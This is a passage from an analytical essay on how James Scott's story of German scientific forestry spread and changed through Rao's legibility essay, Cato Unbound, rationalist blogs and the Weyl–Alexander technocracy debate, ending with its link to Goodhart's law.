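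It is credible that some second crops of pure spruce did badly, and Gayer's movement and Plochmann both support this. The claim that German forests in general lost 20 to 30 percent of their yield goes beyond anything Scott cites.

### *Waldsterben*

Scott gives no date or source for his claim that *Waldsterben* entered German as a word for the worst spruce failures. The nearest endnotes in *Seeing Like a State* are for the Plochmann quotation just before the claim and for a later point about insects and birds. The word doesn't appear in the lines he quotes from Plochmann, and Lowood doesn't use it when he describes the damage from monocultures.

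Most Germans who know the word "Waldsterben" associate it with the 1980s, when West Germans feared that acid rain and other air pollution were killing their forests. Many of the sick trees stood in spruce plantations, so pollution damage would have been easy to confuse with soil exhaustion. Trees that suffer from dirty air may recover when the air improves, but a plantation that has exhausted its soil should go on doing badly. In the early 2000s, pure spruce stands that had survived in the Ore Mountains, on Saxony's southern border, were growing their crowns back, which cleaner air would explain much more easily than a change in the soil would. The same kind of stand was still vulnerable to bark beetles in the dry summer of 2003, which supports what Scott says about pests but doesn't bear on his use of "Waldsterben".

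Scott could be right that someone used *Waldsterben* earlier for failing spruce, but his claim is doubtful without a quotation from a forester who did. A retelling that ends with the foresters coining a term for their own disaster relies on the least documented sentence in his account.

### The villagers

The claim that scientific forestry ruined the villagers is harder to judge, because the two writers Scott mainly relies on were interested in other things. Lowood writes about officials and their calculations. He mentions that people grazed animals in the woods and used the windfall nuts, and that these traditional privileges had long discouraged officials from defining precisely what counted as forest. From the 1760s, reformers argued that the forest could be defined exactly. Villagers could have lost out once officials applied such a definition, but Lowood doesn't follow what happened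 to them.

The parable does not distinguish between two ways villagers could have lost their living. A state could take away their right to graze animals or gather wood, even in a forest of old oaks. That is a dispute over property, and planting a more varied forest would not have settled it. Villagers could also keep the right but find nothing worth gathering under the spruce, and only this loss is a result of monoculture.

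Showing that villagers were ruined would require evidence from particular places, such as how many animals a village grazed before and after the planting, whether it received compensation for lost rights, and whether people moved away. Scott gives none of this. It is reasonable to repeat that villagers lost useful things from the forest, but his evidence doesn't show that they were ruined.

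## How did the story reach technology blogs, and what did Venkatesh Rao change in 2010?

Economists and libertarians were among the first outside Scott's field to pick up the forest story. They read it as a story about central planning and kept some details that Rao later dropped.

### DeLong and Hayek

The Berkeley economist Brad DeLong reviewed Scott's book in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), written for a journal of the Austrian school, whose economists had argued against central planning since the 1920s. DeLong describes himself as a liberal Keynesian and social democrat, but he thought the Austrians had won that argument long ago.

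DeLong retells the forest story in three short paragraphs. He says forest owners profited "for the first century or so" as they cut more and more valuable trees, before the storms, pests and worn-out soil of Scott's account. He therefore includes the method's long success, but he leaves out the counting and, where Scott has a royal treasury, has the money go to "forest-owners". He also uses *Waldsterben* for the general outcome, while Scott used it only for the worst cases.

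DeLong asks why Scott chose to open with a failure. A century or so earlier, farmers and experimenters in England had successfully applied systematic knowledge to nature, working out which crop rotations and soil additions would give the highest yield the land could sustain. He answers that Scott considered the forest typical of how states treated people in the twentieth century. He doesn't mention that the farmers also got results sooner, since a bad crop rotation shows within a few harvests rather than after a century. The two cases suggest that experiments work when the results come back quickly.

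DeLong's main complaint is that Scott had rediscovered Friedrich Hayek without saying so. Hayek, an Austrian economist and Nobel laureate, argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people on the spot, and that no planning board could collect it. DeLong thought this was Scott's central theme too. Yet he found no entry in Scott's index for Ludwig von Mises, who had started the argument, and no reference to Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Scott does mention Hayek several times. He says in *Seeing Like a State* that he isn't arguing for unrestrained markets, and names Hayek and Milton Friedman as people who did.

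DeLong's comparison works well for Soviet farms and Tanzanian villages, but the forest is a poor example of Hayek's point. Hayek's argument depends on local people knowing better than the planner, and nobody in Scott's account knew what spruce would do to the soil. Prices wouldn't have helped either. Spruce sold well, which is how DeLong's forest owners got rich, so private owners in a free market would probably have planted the same trees.

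### Scott tells it again

In September 2010 Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, asked Scott for a lead essay and three other people for replies. In its introduction, the magazine said that his book had become influential in "an unexpected corner", among market liberals.

Most of *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott's essay in Cato Unbound, is about names. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the small road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call the same road the Durham Road. These names work for the people who use them, but several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. Scott imagines a driver bleeding after a crash who tells the ambulance service that he is on the Durham Road, and the dispatcher has to ask which one. The state's name for the road, Route 77, is unambiguous. Legibility could save a life in this example, but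 it also depends on who is reading, since the local names were always clear to local people.

Scott then retells the forest story in five paragraphs. He keeps the revenue motive, the sample plots, the straight rows, the used-up soil and the efforts to bring back birds and insects. He still says that the planted forest was "a resounding success" for nearly a century, but he now calls the long-run consequences "catastrophic", where the book had quoted a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. He drops the wood shortage, the damaged condition of the old woods, the admission that nobody could fully carry out the plan, and the sentence about a disaster for peasants. He still lists things villagers took from the forest, such as fodder and bark, but only to show what the treasury overlooked.

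In a footnote, the author admits the problem: "In abbreviating, of course, I simplify as well." The author's own short version was harsher than the original, so later bloggers aren't solely to blame for the harshness. The qualifications take up space and make the story less striking.

He ended with the book's warning that large companies also simplify, and added that the profit motive produces tunnel vision that is, if anything, more extreme than the foresters'.

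Timothy B. Lee, a technology policy scholar at Princeton and the Cato Institute, agreed. His Cato Unbound reply, *Seeing Like a Movie Mogul*, compares the foresters to Hollywood studios. A 1998 American law gave copyright holders a veto over the design of machines that play their films. The studios used it to make manufacturers accept digital rights management, software locks that block every use of a film except those on a set list. As a result, most DVD players would not let people fast-forward through the commercials. Music CDs had no such locks, so people could copy them to computers and portable players. Lee says this freedom made the iPod possible.

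Lee makes a similar argument about software. Companies that sell programs by the copy focus on how many copies they sell, and their licences stop users from studying, sharing or changing the code. Users who wanted to do those things built free software, which Lee calls the "natural forest" to the commercial industry's "production" forest. He also thinks software patents made a fast-changing industry more legible to big companies by turning vague ideas into "technologies" that they could buy, license and put on a balance sheet.

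Lee's argument has no equivalent of the second rotation. He argues only that customers lost uses that nobody could charge for, not that the locks or licences would ruin the companies that imposed them. He is therefore retelling the villagers' half of the story, in which a scheme serves its owners and takes something from other people. That makes his analogy fairly safe, because it doesn't depend on what happened to the soil.

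The other two replies were more favourable to legibility. The economist Donald Boudreaux argued that standard names and measures let strangers trade over long distances. DeLong, in his second piece on Scott, used a late Roman example to argue that a state can't protect people it can't see. The following May, an anarchist think tank, the Center for a Stateless Society, also published a paper on Scott, *Legibility & Control* (2011), which suggests that he probably owed part of the idea to Michel Foucault's history of prisons.

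### Rao's seven steps

Rao had published his essay a few weeks before the Cato exchange, on 26 July 2010. Its main contribution is a recipe for failure, which Ribbonfarm sets out in seven steps. In short form, the reformers:

1. Look at something complicated, such as the social life of an old city.
2. Fail to understand how it works in detail.
3. Decide that the thing is irrational, when the real problem is their own limited understanding.
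4. Imagine a clean, idealized version to put in its place.
5. Argue that this version must be the rational one because it is simple and orderly.
6. Impose it by authoritarian power, and knock down the old version if necessary.
7. Watch it fail horribly.

Rao thought the big mistake was the third step, in which people conclude that something makes no sense because they don't understand it. This idea appealed to programmers, who may inherit an old program, delete a strange line of code because they can't see what it is for, and learn months later that it was preventing a rare crash. Rao himself compares the reformers' psychology to the urge to throw old software away and start again, and he cites a well-known essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky that warns against doing so.

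Rao's explanation differs from Scott's. In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott says that officials simplify partly because they can't take everything in, but also because they have no reason to describe a whole forest or society when they only want to tax it. A treasury official who leaves the medicinal herbs out of his accounts may understand them perfectly well. Rao's forestry paragraph mentions the state's interest in revenue, but his recipe leaves interests out. He says the failure comes from "a flawed pattern of reasoning rather than values".

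In a reply to a commenter, Rao distinguishes two kinds of bad government. In the first, officials mean well but misunderstand the place they govern, and better thinking can reduce the damage. In the second, they understand it well enough but run it for their own benefit. Rao says his post is about the first kind. Scientific forestry is at least partly an example of the second, because Scott concedes in an endnote that states usually tried to control or stamp out villagers' uses of the woods.

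The foresters don't fit the recipe very well in other ways. They faced something complicated and failed to understand the soil, but in Lowood's history they mostly complained that the woods were ruined, which was often true, not that the woods were irrational. They first planted spruce to repair the woods, not to create a utopia. The first crop also succeeded, so those who planted it never saw it fail. The recipe fits a city like Brasília much better, which may be why Rao uses a city to illustrate the first step and says the pattern is perhaps most evident in urban planning.

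Rao also made the pattern much more general than Scott had. Scott wrote that he was "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning or even against high modernism. He thought high-modernist plans could spur reform in countries with parliaments and organized citizens, because the planners had to negotiate. Rao's recipe includes a step for authoritarian power but leaves out whether anyone can resist it. Rao calls the result a basic failure of human thought that can happen in any period and under any ideology.

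### Fear of disorder

Rao suspects that people keep making this mistake because legibility calms the anxiety they feel when something looks chaotic. His evidence is an anecdote from *Mind Wide Open*, a book in which the writer Steven Johnson has his own brain scanned. Johnson suggested starting with random noise as a neutral image. The researcher told him that noise makes people's brains "go crazy" as they hunt for a pattern, and that it is better to start with a checkerboard.

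Rao calls the idea a conjecture, and one remark about brain scans, passed on through two writers, is very little evidence about governments. The conjecture isn't needed to explain the forests, because foresters had a practical reason to want even, predictable stands: their employers' income went up and down. It might partly explain the later taste for tidy forests, but a wish to impress inspectors would explain that too.

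In an aside, Rao explains apparent chaos more precisely by contrasting Shannon entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. Shannon entropy depends on how unpredictable data looks statistically, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the data. The digits of π have high entropy but low Kolmogorov complexity. A million of them look like random digits, which would take about 3.3 million bits to store, but a very short program can print them all. Rao suggests that complex realities also look like noise but have a simpler structure underneath.

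This is a neat idea, but it undercuts the warning. If an old forest were like π, a clever enough planner could find the short rule and manage the forest from an office. A commenter noticed this and asked why good approximations using simple formulas shouldn't then work. Scott thinks nearly the opposite, that there are limits "in principle" to what anyone is likely to know about a complex order that works. The forest's history seems to support him, since he says that scientists still didn't entirely understand the trouble in the soil two centuries later.

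### The forest in five sentences

Rao's forestry paragraph has five sentences and fewer than 120 words. Of the eight elements in Scott's account, it keeps the revenue motive, the measuring and the remaking of the forest. It omits the successful first rotation, the century that passed before the decline became clear, the reason for the decline, the villagers, the nest boxes and Scott's caveats.

Rao also slightly changed the parts of the story he kept. He says the state wanted "tax revenues" from forestry, but Scott mostly describes crown forests, which earned money through timber sales. The state in Scott's account was managing its own property badly, and a private landowner could have made the same mistake. Rao calls the old woods "wild and unruly" and doesn't mention that people had been cutting and grazing them for centuries. He does describe the change to orderly stands as "gradual",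 which is more accurate than versions in which the foresters clear everything at once.

Rao makes his strongest claim in the last sentence of the paragraph, where he says the catastrophes that followed "were inevitable", but he doesn't explain why there. The used-up humus and shallow roots would give readers some reason to expect the second crop to do worse. Without those details, the claim depends on a general belief that monocultures fail. Even Scott says only that monocultures are more fragile "as a rule", and the improving site classes in southern Bavaria show that later spruce did not do worse everywhere.

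Rao also takes legibility more literally than Scott does. He insists that it is not a metaphor, and that the old forests were "literally illegible to the state surveyor's eyes", but Beckmann's assistants could count the trees in a mixed wood with a box of nails. Scott's idea has more to do with paperwork than eyesight. He writes that, at the limit, nobody would have to see the forest at all, because the chief forester could read it from the tables and maps in his office.

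Rao's alternative, learning about the whole by "walking among the trees", would not have exposed the problem. Anyone who walked through a first crop of spruce in, say, 1850 would have seen healthy trees. To notice that the next crop was growing more slowly, someone needed records of the first, so Plochmann's evidence for the decline comes from the same habit of measurement that the story is used to warn against.

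### From governments to private lives

The essay soon moves from forestry to other cases. Rao considers a theory that British officials in India turned a flexible social order into a rigid caste system by writing it down and enforcing what they had written. He says he doesn't know whether the theory is true, but that Scott's model would describe it perfectly if it were. He then proposes that the Roman Empire fell in a similar way, though he was still partway through reading Gibbon's history of it. Scott had warned of this temptation in himself, writing that anyone who has made a new pair of lenses will want to look at everything through them.

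Rao gives one paragraph near the end to companies and individuals, his main interest. For companies, he mostly refers readers to other writing, including his own series on office politics, *The Gervais Principle*. He adds one good historical point from Scott, that Soviet planning borrowed from American factory management, which Lenin first criticized and later embraced. The book gives some support for extending the argument to companies, since Scott names large commercial firms alongside states when he introduces the forest example.

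Rao offers much less support for his claim about individuals. He writes that people who can't examine themselves closely apply "dumb 12-step formulas to their lives and fail", but he gives no example. Unlike a state, a person who adopts a rigid plan for his own life suffers the consequences himself, and he can usually abandon the plan, whereas the villagers could not cancel the forest plan.

Rao admits that the process sometimes turns out well. Besides time zones, he mentions the metric system, which replaced many local measures. It was unfair to some people and suited some local purposes badly, but it made communication and long-distance trade easier. In such cases, he says, power only moves from local interests to more distant ones. He still thinks the formula is dangerous, because the reformers believe they have found what is best for everyone and don't weigh the costs against the benefits.

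That is a reasonable criticism of the reformers, but it creates a problem for the recipe. Rao says we owe standard time to "this high-modernist formula", so the same steps can lead to horrible failure or to a working railway timetable, and he doesn't say how to predict which. The forest would have been a useful case here, because for most of a century it looked like a success of the same kind as the metric system, but Rao left that success out.

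He doubts that agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and corrects it as it goes, would prevent this sort of failure, though he says he hasn't thought it through. The delay missing from his version of the forest story would have given him a reason, because short cycles help only when mistakes show up within a few cycles.

### The poplars of Tuscany

Rao's essay opens with two photographs from Scott's book, used with Scott's permission, which he says illustrate the idea "graphically and literally". One shows an irregular wood and the other shows straight rows of trees, so readers can grasp the point quickly with little help from the text. His forestry paragraph refers back to one of them as an illustration of scientific forestry.

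Scott's less dramatic captions in *Seeing Like a State* describe the irregular wood as a "mixed temperate forest, part managed, part natural regeneration", so it is not wild, and the straight rows as "one aisle of a managed poplar forest in Tuscany". Neither caption mentions Germany or spruce, and Rao's text doesn't mention the poplars or Tuscany. At least one other blogger had already made a similar mistake in January 2010, presenting the two pictures as an old-growth forest and the result of scientific forestry.

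Scott bears some responsibility for this, because he put the photographs in the middle of his account of German forests. They fairly illustrate irregular and regular woods, but they aren't evidence of what happened in Prussia or Saxony. Poplar is an especially poor substitute because it is a broadleaf tree, and Plochmann blamed much of the decline on slowly rotting spruce litter. The photographs also don't show a failing second crop, and the trees in the tidy plantation look healthy.

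### How the essay spread

Readers seem to have found the essay gradually. In 2011 another of Rao's posts, a history of the corporation, went viral, and he ran a roundup of his older work on Ribbonfarm for the new readers. At least one commenter on the legibility essay had come from a highlights post.

Some of the comments test the idea better than the essay does. In August 2011 gwern, a pseudonymous writer also active on LessWrong, classified the Byzantine Empire's institutions by legibility. Its taxes were highly legible. Officials fixed a total and divided it among provinces, cities and villages with little allowance for bad harvests, which gwern calls "harsh but very efficient". Its alliances were secretive and changeable, and therefore illegible. The empire lasted for centuries with both, which suggests that legibility suits some jobs and not others.

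A month later, someone who had lived in Brasília for more than ten years objected to Rao's picture of the city. The commenter wrote that foreigners say nobody walks there because they look for people beside the roads, while residents walk on the grass a few metres away. On this account, Scott had looked at a complex place, failed to understand it and then, as in Rao's third step, blamed the place. One happy resident can't settle whether Brasília works, and the same comment says that the surrounding cities suffer from crime. But the objection is a good one, because it uses Rao's own argument against him and because a short, tidy story about a failed plan is also a simplification.

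As early as November 2010, a commenter named Nico saw "strong parallels" in artificial intelligence. He argued that researchers kept trying to build minds that humans could understand, while messy methods that imitate evolution found solutions that were hard to follow but worked better. He thought neural networks were another example of the researchers' mistake and had led nowhere. He was badly wrong about that, but his broader point holds up better, since the neural networks that later succeeded are also very hard to understand. His worry was that legible machines wouldn't work, not that illegible ones might be dangerous.

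The essay then spread through personal blogs and recommendations. The 2013 blog post *Sunday Links 5* calls it an outstanding summary, and its author put Scott's book on a reading list immediately after finishing the essay. In April 2014 Ribbonfarm published a guest post on how to stop insiders from capturing an organization, which its author announced as *Consensual Hells* (2014), subtitled "The legibility tradeoff". The programmer Patrick Dubroy (2016) shared the essay on Twitter and credited another user for the link. A full annotated copy of the Ribbonfarm essay appeared on Devon Zuegel's website in September 2019, and a page of notes from January 2020 quotes the Ribbonfarm recipe beside a link marked "HN", presumably for Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Rao listed the essay second among his better-known posts in *For New Readers*.

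These traces show that people kept sharing the essay for a decade, but not how many read it or how many LessWrong users learned the forest story from Rao before Alexander's review in 2017. A later LessWrong post, *Legibility*, recommends Alexander's review for concrete examples and Rao's essay for the shortest possible introduction.

The meaning of "legibility" drifted as more people used the word. On Ribbonfarm, Rao himself came to treat illegibility as desirable, arguing that a group is more stable when its members' exact status is hard to read. MacIver (2020), in *Legibility as a relationship*, refers newcomers to Rao but admits to using the concept "wrong". He defines illegibility as the amount of work a particular observer must do to understand a system. This usefully corrects Rao, who often writes as if a forest were simply legible or not, though Scott had already made a similar point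 with the two names for the Durham road.

The London School of Economics blog post *The illogic of legibility* (2021) defines legibility as a "very human tendency" to simplify complex systems in order to control them. Scott had used the word for a quality of the place or the population, and attributed the wish to control to the state. The post took its recipe from Rao, and its definition shares his emphasis on psychology.

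In a review of Scott's book, Recto asks why so many people in technology like it. He partly credits influential figures such as Alexander, but suspects that technologists also sense a deep connection between legibility and their own work. That seems right, since a programmer designing a database has to decide what it can record, much as a forester does when drawing up a table.

Rao probably did more to spread the word "legibility" than to spread the forest story. The LessWrong post, the notes from 2020 and the LSE post all quote his recipe, which doesn't mention trees.

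## What did rationalists conclude from the story, and who objected?

In the years after Alexander reviewed Scott's book in 2017, he and others argued about whether the book shows that experts shouldn't plan other people's lives at all, or only that they shouldn't do it without listening to those people and getting their consent. The main participants argued from Soviet farms, Brasília and similar cases. Unfortunately, they left out the forest, where consultation would probably have helped the villagers but not the soil.

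### Why people like stories about failed experts

One of the best objections predates all the blog posts. "The Aestheticising Vice", the economist Paul Seabright's 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books, describes a vineyard in Languedoc, in southern France. Aimé and Véronique Guibert, a wealthy couple who had never made wine, bought it in the early 1970s. They consulted two professors, an expert on winemaking and an expert on its geology. The professors told them that the site was close to ideal in theory and that they could make great wine there if they followed the science carefully enough, though the conventional view was that great wine came from traditions nobody could copy. The Guiberts followed the advice and declared their first vintage in 1978. A French guide compared it to Château Lafite, one of the most famous wines of Bordeaux.

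Seabright said that nobody he told this story to expected it to end well. He thought people prefer stories in which textbook knowledge fails, and forget the preference when their children fall ill or they have to board a plane. He wrote that Scott was "definitely in storytelling mode" and seemed unaware of the bias.

This helps explain why the forest story spreads, but it doesn't show that the story is false. The vineyard is also just one story, and Seabright picked it because it succeeded. The Guiberts had advantages over the foresters because they risked their own money on a single site and could taste the results within a decade. The vineyard was less than thirty years old when Seabright wrote about it, and at that age a first crop of spruce would have made an equally good story about experts who were right.

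Years later, a member of the rationalist community reposted the opening of Seabright's review, explaining that people often brought up Scott's book in debates about systems, some of them shallow. One reply was that the "meme version" of the book works as a corrective. Planners who ignored local knowledge did real damage, but giving up on modern methods would also mean giving up today's higher crop yields. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since hardly anyone in the discussion thought that either local knowledge or modern methods were enough alone. The corrective is useful to someone who trusts planners too much, but a reader who knows planning mainly through the forest story probably needs the opposite one.

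Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, called the book underwhelming in May 2017. He liked its early chapters on taxation, where even an honest report of a farmer's harvest was of little use to the central government because the farmer's village had its own definition of a bushel. He noted that standard measures sometimes helped the peasants by making their taxes fairer and more predictable. But he didn't want 250 pages of evidence that Soviet-style planning was destructive, which he thought was painfully obvious by the time Scott published. Like DeLong, he thought the book echoed Hayek.

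McCluskey's most useful point concerns Tanzania, where the government moved peasants into planned villages. Scott's account centres on this policy. Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, also considered it a disaster, but gave it only one paragraph. McCluskey got the impression from Fukuyama that Tanzania's efforts at legibility did more good than harm, mainly because a common language helped people cooperate. Evidence could in principle settle that disagreement. McCluskey ended by advising people to read Alexander's review instead of the book.

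*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* blames authoritarianism for the disasters Scott describes. Scott lists four conditions for the worst of them, and the review compares this to listing dry brush, drought, strong winds and "a committed arsonist" as four causes of a wildfire. It also criticizes Scott for ignoring the Green Revolution, in which crops developed by Western science greatly raised harvests. The arsonist comparison works for famines that a dictator caused by force, but it doesn't explain the second crop of spruce, which would have grown just as badly under an elected government. The review also claims that Scott considers all order false, which overstates his position.

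### Weyl's case against technocrats

The longest argument began with Glen Weyl, an economist who specialises in mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that make auctions, votes and similar procedures produce good results. *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) criticised the belief that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy and that the public should judge only the final results. Weyl named the rationalist community, effective altruism and AI alignment (the attempt to make powerful AI systems pursue good goals) among the more extreme examples. He brings in Scott's book partway through the essay, as "perhaps the definitive treatment" of the dangers of technocracy, and never mentions the forest, although Alexander later said that the essay starts with a summary of the book.

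His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A formal model has to leave things out, or it would be as useless as a map the size of the country.
2. The people who build it are a small and unrepresentative group, so they tend to miss gaps that don't affect people like themselves.
3. If outsiders can respond only to final results, a disaster has to happen before anyone corrects the model.
4. Outsiders therefore need to understand the design well enough to criticise it while the experts are still working on it.

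Weyl's main historical example for the third step is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s. Stalin's circle believed that Ukrainian nationalists were distorting reports about the harvest, so it treated early warnings as sabotage and punished the people who brought them, which discouraged further warnings. Historians disagree about what Stalin intended, but the example is a convincing description of how a government can cut itself off from bad news.

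He also points out that experts persuade each other through papers, seminars and long conversations, but ask the public to communicate through votes, prices, survey answers and "likes". If those channels carried all the important information, he argues, experts could use them with each other too.

Weyl accepted technical design but asked designers to give up some efficiency so that ordinary people could understand their designs. He preferred property websites with posted prices to the complicated auctions that governments use to sell radio spectrum. Applying the same argument to AI, he said that if some information about what is good can never be formalized, a small group can't solve alignment as rationalists pose it. He compared the project to trying to ensure that a brilliant dictator will be kind, and thought it better not to have a dictator.

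### Alexander's reply

Alexander responded in January 2021 with *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* on Astral Codex Ten. He complained that everyone discusses the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília and the New York road builder Robert Moses. He proposed five other cases in which experts or officials pressed for a plan over the objections of people it affected: compulsory vaccination, school desegregation, the American interstate highways, climate policy and coronavirus lockdowns. James Scott's cases might therefore be memorable because they are unusual.

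This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that top-down plans always fail, but some of the five cases are weaker than others. Weyl, in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, objected that school desegregation came out of decades of community activism, not just a court of experts. He also thought that the coronavirus was a poor argument for technocracy, since Taiwan had done best with a response led partly by Audrey Tang, a minister who disliked the rationalist scene in Silicon Valley. Neither of them pursued a problem with the highways. By Alexander's own account, when the government couldn't crush local protests, it moved the roads to places with less political influence. The highways helped drivers but harmed the people in the way, much as a profitable spruce plantation harmed villagers who had grazed their animals on the land.

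Weyl also pointed out that his essay covered more than the usual three failures. It discussed the 2008 financial crisis, the sudden privatisations in Eastern Europe and recent spectrum auctions, and Alexander answered none of these.

Alexander's argument about definitions was stronger. Weyl had defined technocrats by their training in formal methods and their use of statistics and experiments, but Moses had no training in city planning, and nobody chose the Soviet leaders on merit. Oscar Niemeyer, the architect of Brasília, didn't build a planned village and an ordinary one to compare them. Their failures are weak evidence about people who do run such tests. Alexander separated five things that Weyl had combined under one word: whether a system is planned or grows by itself, whether a fixed rule or human judgment decides, how democratic the government is, whether experts or the public prevail,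 and whether planners consult the people affected.

He also noticed that Weyl and Scott use "legibility" in opposite senses. Scott means how well officials can understand the population, while Weyl means how well the population can understand the officials' plans. One can increase while the other decreases. For example, tables of standard trees made a forest much easier for the treasury to understand, but few villagers could have checked the calculations.

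Part of the reply defends fixed rules. Alexander wrote that a rule is "constraining on purpose", because people who use their judgment can also use it to cheat. A formula that divides a state into compact voting districts might slightly favour one party by accident, but a committee from that party can draw every district to its own advantage. He said that in the 1920s American colleges replaced entrance tests with a broader assessment of character in order to admit fewer Jews. He also described a statistical rule that diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did, and usually better than doctors who combined the rule with their own judgment.

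Weyl replied that he designs mechanisms for a living and could hardly oppose them. He conceded that he didn't know the rationalists' views well, but thought that Alexander's faith in the neutrality of rules was the problem, since someone chooses the rule and decides which objections count. He also claimed that most useful technologies came from people who shared his criticisms, and named a few, such as the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. This argument is weak because such a list has the same selection problem as a list of failed plans. *Why Glen Weyl is a technocrat*, a LessWrong post, accused Weyl of technocracy in turn, arguing that the coronavirus plan he had helped write was much worse than Tang's.

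Alexander clearly had the better argument on pandemics. In 2019 Weyl had listed biological catastrophes among the "extremely unlikely" risks that effective altruists worried about. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, spent almost $50 million on pandemic preparedness and biosecurity between 2014 and 2019, and the coronavirus emerged a few months after Weyl's essay. One correct judgment doesn't prove that the movement's method is reliable, but Alexander didn't pick the example to suit his case, because Weyl had already raised it.

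Alexander gave no argument against the AI section of Weyl's essay. He said only that it was much worse than the rest and that passing over it would be kinder.

### What consultation would have done for the forest

Weyl and Alexander are each right about part of the forest story. Weyl's remedy would have helped the villagers, at least if they had been able to refuse. They didn't need a theory of soil to know they were losing pasture, and they could have said so before anyone planted a tree. But merely asking them would probably have changed little where officials wanted them out anyway. Alexander raised a similar doubt when he wondered whether seeking democratic feedback meant putting a suggestion box outside a government office.

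Consulting the villagers would have done much less for the soil, since they had no obvious way to foresee the damage either. A village with a veto might have prevented the damage by accident, by blocking the plantation to save its grazing, but it would also have blocked the new timber when officials feared a shortage. Alexander makes this complaint about housing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he says neighbours tell the planners who consult them to build nothing.

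His defence of rules has a similar limit. Hartig's rule of a constant harvest was a good safeguard against a ruler who wanted to sell all his timber at once, but it did not protect against a mistake about the soil that the foresters and the ruler shared. A rule can control greed fairly well only if whoever writes it understands what it needs to protect.

Strange Loop Canon's *On Scott contra Weyl* suggests that technocratic methods suit physics and medicine but cause trouble when people apply them to a society. The forest doesn't fit this division, because tree growth is a physical process and the foresters still misjudged it, since the results took so long to arrive.

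### Napoleon's reforms as a test

In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *The Consequences Of Radical Reform*, Alexander tried to replace the exchange of examples with a test. Between 1792 and 1815, French armies occupied parts of Europe, abolished the guilds and the remains of feudalism, and imposed a new legal code. Nearby territories were not occupied. Before giving the answer, Alexander asked readers to estimate the probability that the reformed places did better than the others. One commenter put 70 percent on the wrong answer.

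The answer came from Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, who found that the occupied areas later grew faster. They saw no support for the idea that institutions which evolve are better than ones that somebody designs. In the published version, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) concentrated on 19 German territories, eight of which the French had controlled for between 3 and 19 years. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. West of the river Elbe, where the territories are easiest to compare, the averages were:

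| Year | Occupied | Not occupied | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1875 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

They then adjusted for lasting differences between the territories and for changes that affected all of them. By 1900, each year of French presence was associated with about 0.63 percentage points more urbanization. That comes to 12 points for the Rhineland, which the French held for 19 years. But the estimate is imprecise. If the occupation had made no difference, a result at least this large would turn up about 15 percent of the time, or 28 percent by a method better suited to so few territories. The evidence looked stronger when they tested 1850, 1875 and 1900 together, but not if they gave small territories the same weight as large ones.

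Alexander had several doubts of his own. France might have invaded places near the economic centre of Europe that were going to grow anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues checked for something like this by adjusting for longitude and distance from Paris, and the estimated benefit got larger. Alexander also wondered why Britain, which Napoleon never conquered, had industrialised first. And he thought many of the reforms were obviously good. Letting anyone enter a trade differs from planning Brasília because it removes restrictions rather than telling people how to live.

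Economic historians have criticized the study much more harshly than he did. Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, argued that it misdates the reforms and that the result disappears once the dates are corrected. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, used data on 447 Prussian counties, including 238 that had been under French control. All but 34 of those were in the west, which had weaker landlords and more industry before the French came. After allowing for regional differences, he found no benefit from French rule.

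Edwards also explains how an earlier western lead could have escaped notice. Around 1800, about a quarter of the population lived in towns in western and eastern Prussia alike, but manufacturing employed 9.7 percent of people in the west and only 3.6 percent in the east. Much of the western industry was in the countryside, so a study that measures prosperity by the size of towns would miss it. His data cover only Prussia, but they are far more detailed, and they cast doubt on the claim that the reforms caused growth.

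Even so, Edwards found no benefit, but no harm either. That still fits poorly with the expectation that imposed reforms make things worse, and it doesn't undermine Alexander's more cautious conclusion. He wrote that he had no confidence that such reforms always do damage "outside some book of cherry-picked examples", and that he now gave less weight to the risk of disturbing an old tradition.

The timing should make both sides more careful. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the benefits of the French reforms appeared only after 1850, so an observer in 1850 would have called them a failure. The same observer would have called the spruce plantations a success. Feedback, which Weyl wanted more of, would have been misleading in both cases.

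Alexander seems to have eventually lost patience with the book's admirers. The index entry *Seeing Like A State* quotes a January 2026 post in which he lists varieties of self-hating nerd, including the nerd who gets really into Scott's book and looks down on numbers as "High Modernist".

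## When did the forest become an example of Goodhart's law?

Scott, Rao and Alexander all present the forest as a case of legibility, and none of them names Goodhart's law while telling the story. Two other writers each seem to have made half of the connection. In June 2016 David Manheim, a writer with a background in finance, connected legibility to Goodhart's law in an essay that doesn't mention forests. In February 2017 Taylor Pearson, who writes about business, described the forest as a complex system that people had simplified for the sake of one metric, but he didn't mention the law.

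### What the story already contained

The forest was easy to connect to Goodhart's law because in each version of the story someone increases one quantity and loses something else. Scott had already written that rulers saw the forest almost entirely as one number. Rao's Ribbonfarm essay describes a state "only interested in maximizing tax revenues from forestry". On Slate Star Codex, Alexander calls the Norway spruce the "highest-lumber-yield-per-unit-time" tree.

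Legibility and Goodhart's law are different ideas, and each can occur without the other. Numbering a city's houses makes addresses easier for strangers to find, but nobody treats the numbers as a target. The managers of the Soviet shoe factory aimed for a high shoe count without making the factory easier to inspect. Scott's foresters did both, since they remade the forest to match their tables and managed it for revenue.

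The two ideas also differ in who suffers. Rao compares the planners to the owner who killed the golden goose and to Procrustes, the robber in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit a bed. The goose's owner ruins himself, like someone under Goodhart's law who pursues a bad proxy for his own goal, while Procrustes hurts only his guests.

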